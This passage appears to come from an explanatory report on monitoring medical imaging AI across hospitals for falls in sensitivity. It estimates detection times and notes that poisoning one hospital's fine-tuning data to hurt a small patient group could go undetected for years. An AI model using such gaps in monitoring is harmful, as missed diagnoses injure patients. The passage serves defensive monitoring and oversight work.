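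Ten hospitals of this size that use the same model would together see about 240 sick patients aged up to 20 each year. If they pooled their results, they could detect a fall to 80% in a little over four months instead of 3.6 years. By then, the model would have missed about nine more of these patients than it would have without the fall. If each hospital instead waited until it had seen 86 sick patients of its own, the model would miss about 86 more across the ten hospitals.

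Pooling helps much less if only one hospital has a poisoned version, for instance because someone altered its local fine-tuning data. A fall of 10 percentage points at that hospital becomes only 1 point in the pooled figure. Detecting the smaller fall would take about 7,200 sick patients, or 30 years. The network therefore needs to examine each hospital's results as well as the pooled figure, but an attack on a small group at one hospital could still take years to detect.

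Abtahi and colleagues argue that two privacy laws, HIPAA in the United States and the GDPR in the European Union, hinder this kind of joint monitoring. They say hospitals avoid large-scale searches across identifiable records for fear of breaking the rules. But they acknowledge that both laws allow some processing for healthcare operations or security, and they describe the difficulties as "operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers".

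Their argument is strongest for attacks that investigators can find only by linking individual records, such as the scheme in which recruits give invented histories at appointments. But to monitor a model's sensitivity, each hospital could share only two numbers per group, how many patients it confirmed were sick and how many of those the model missed. Very small counts might still identify someone, so the hospitals might have to combine several months of results, which would slow detection.

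Lee and colleagues recommend shared monitoring networks for hospitals with too few cases or staff, and contracts that require vendors to help. If a group is still too small for a reliable result, they say the hospital should record this as missing evidence rather than as a sign of safety. It could then have radiologists check that group's X-rays more closely while it collects more cases.
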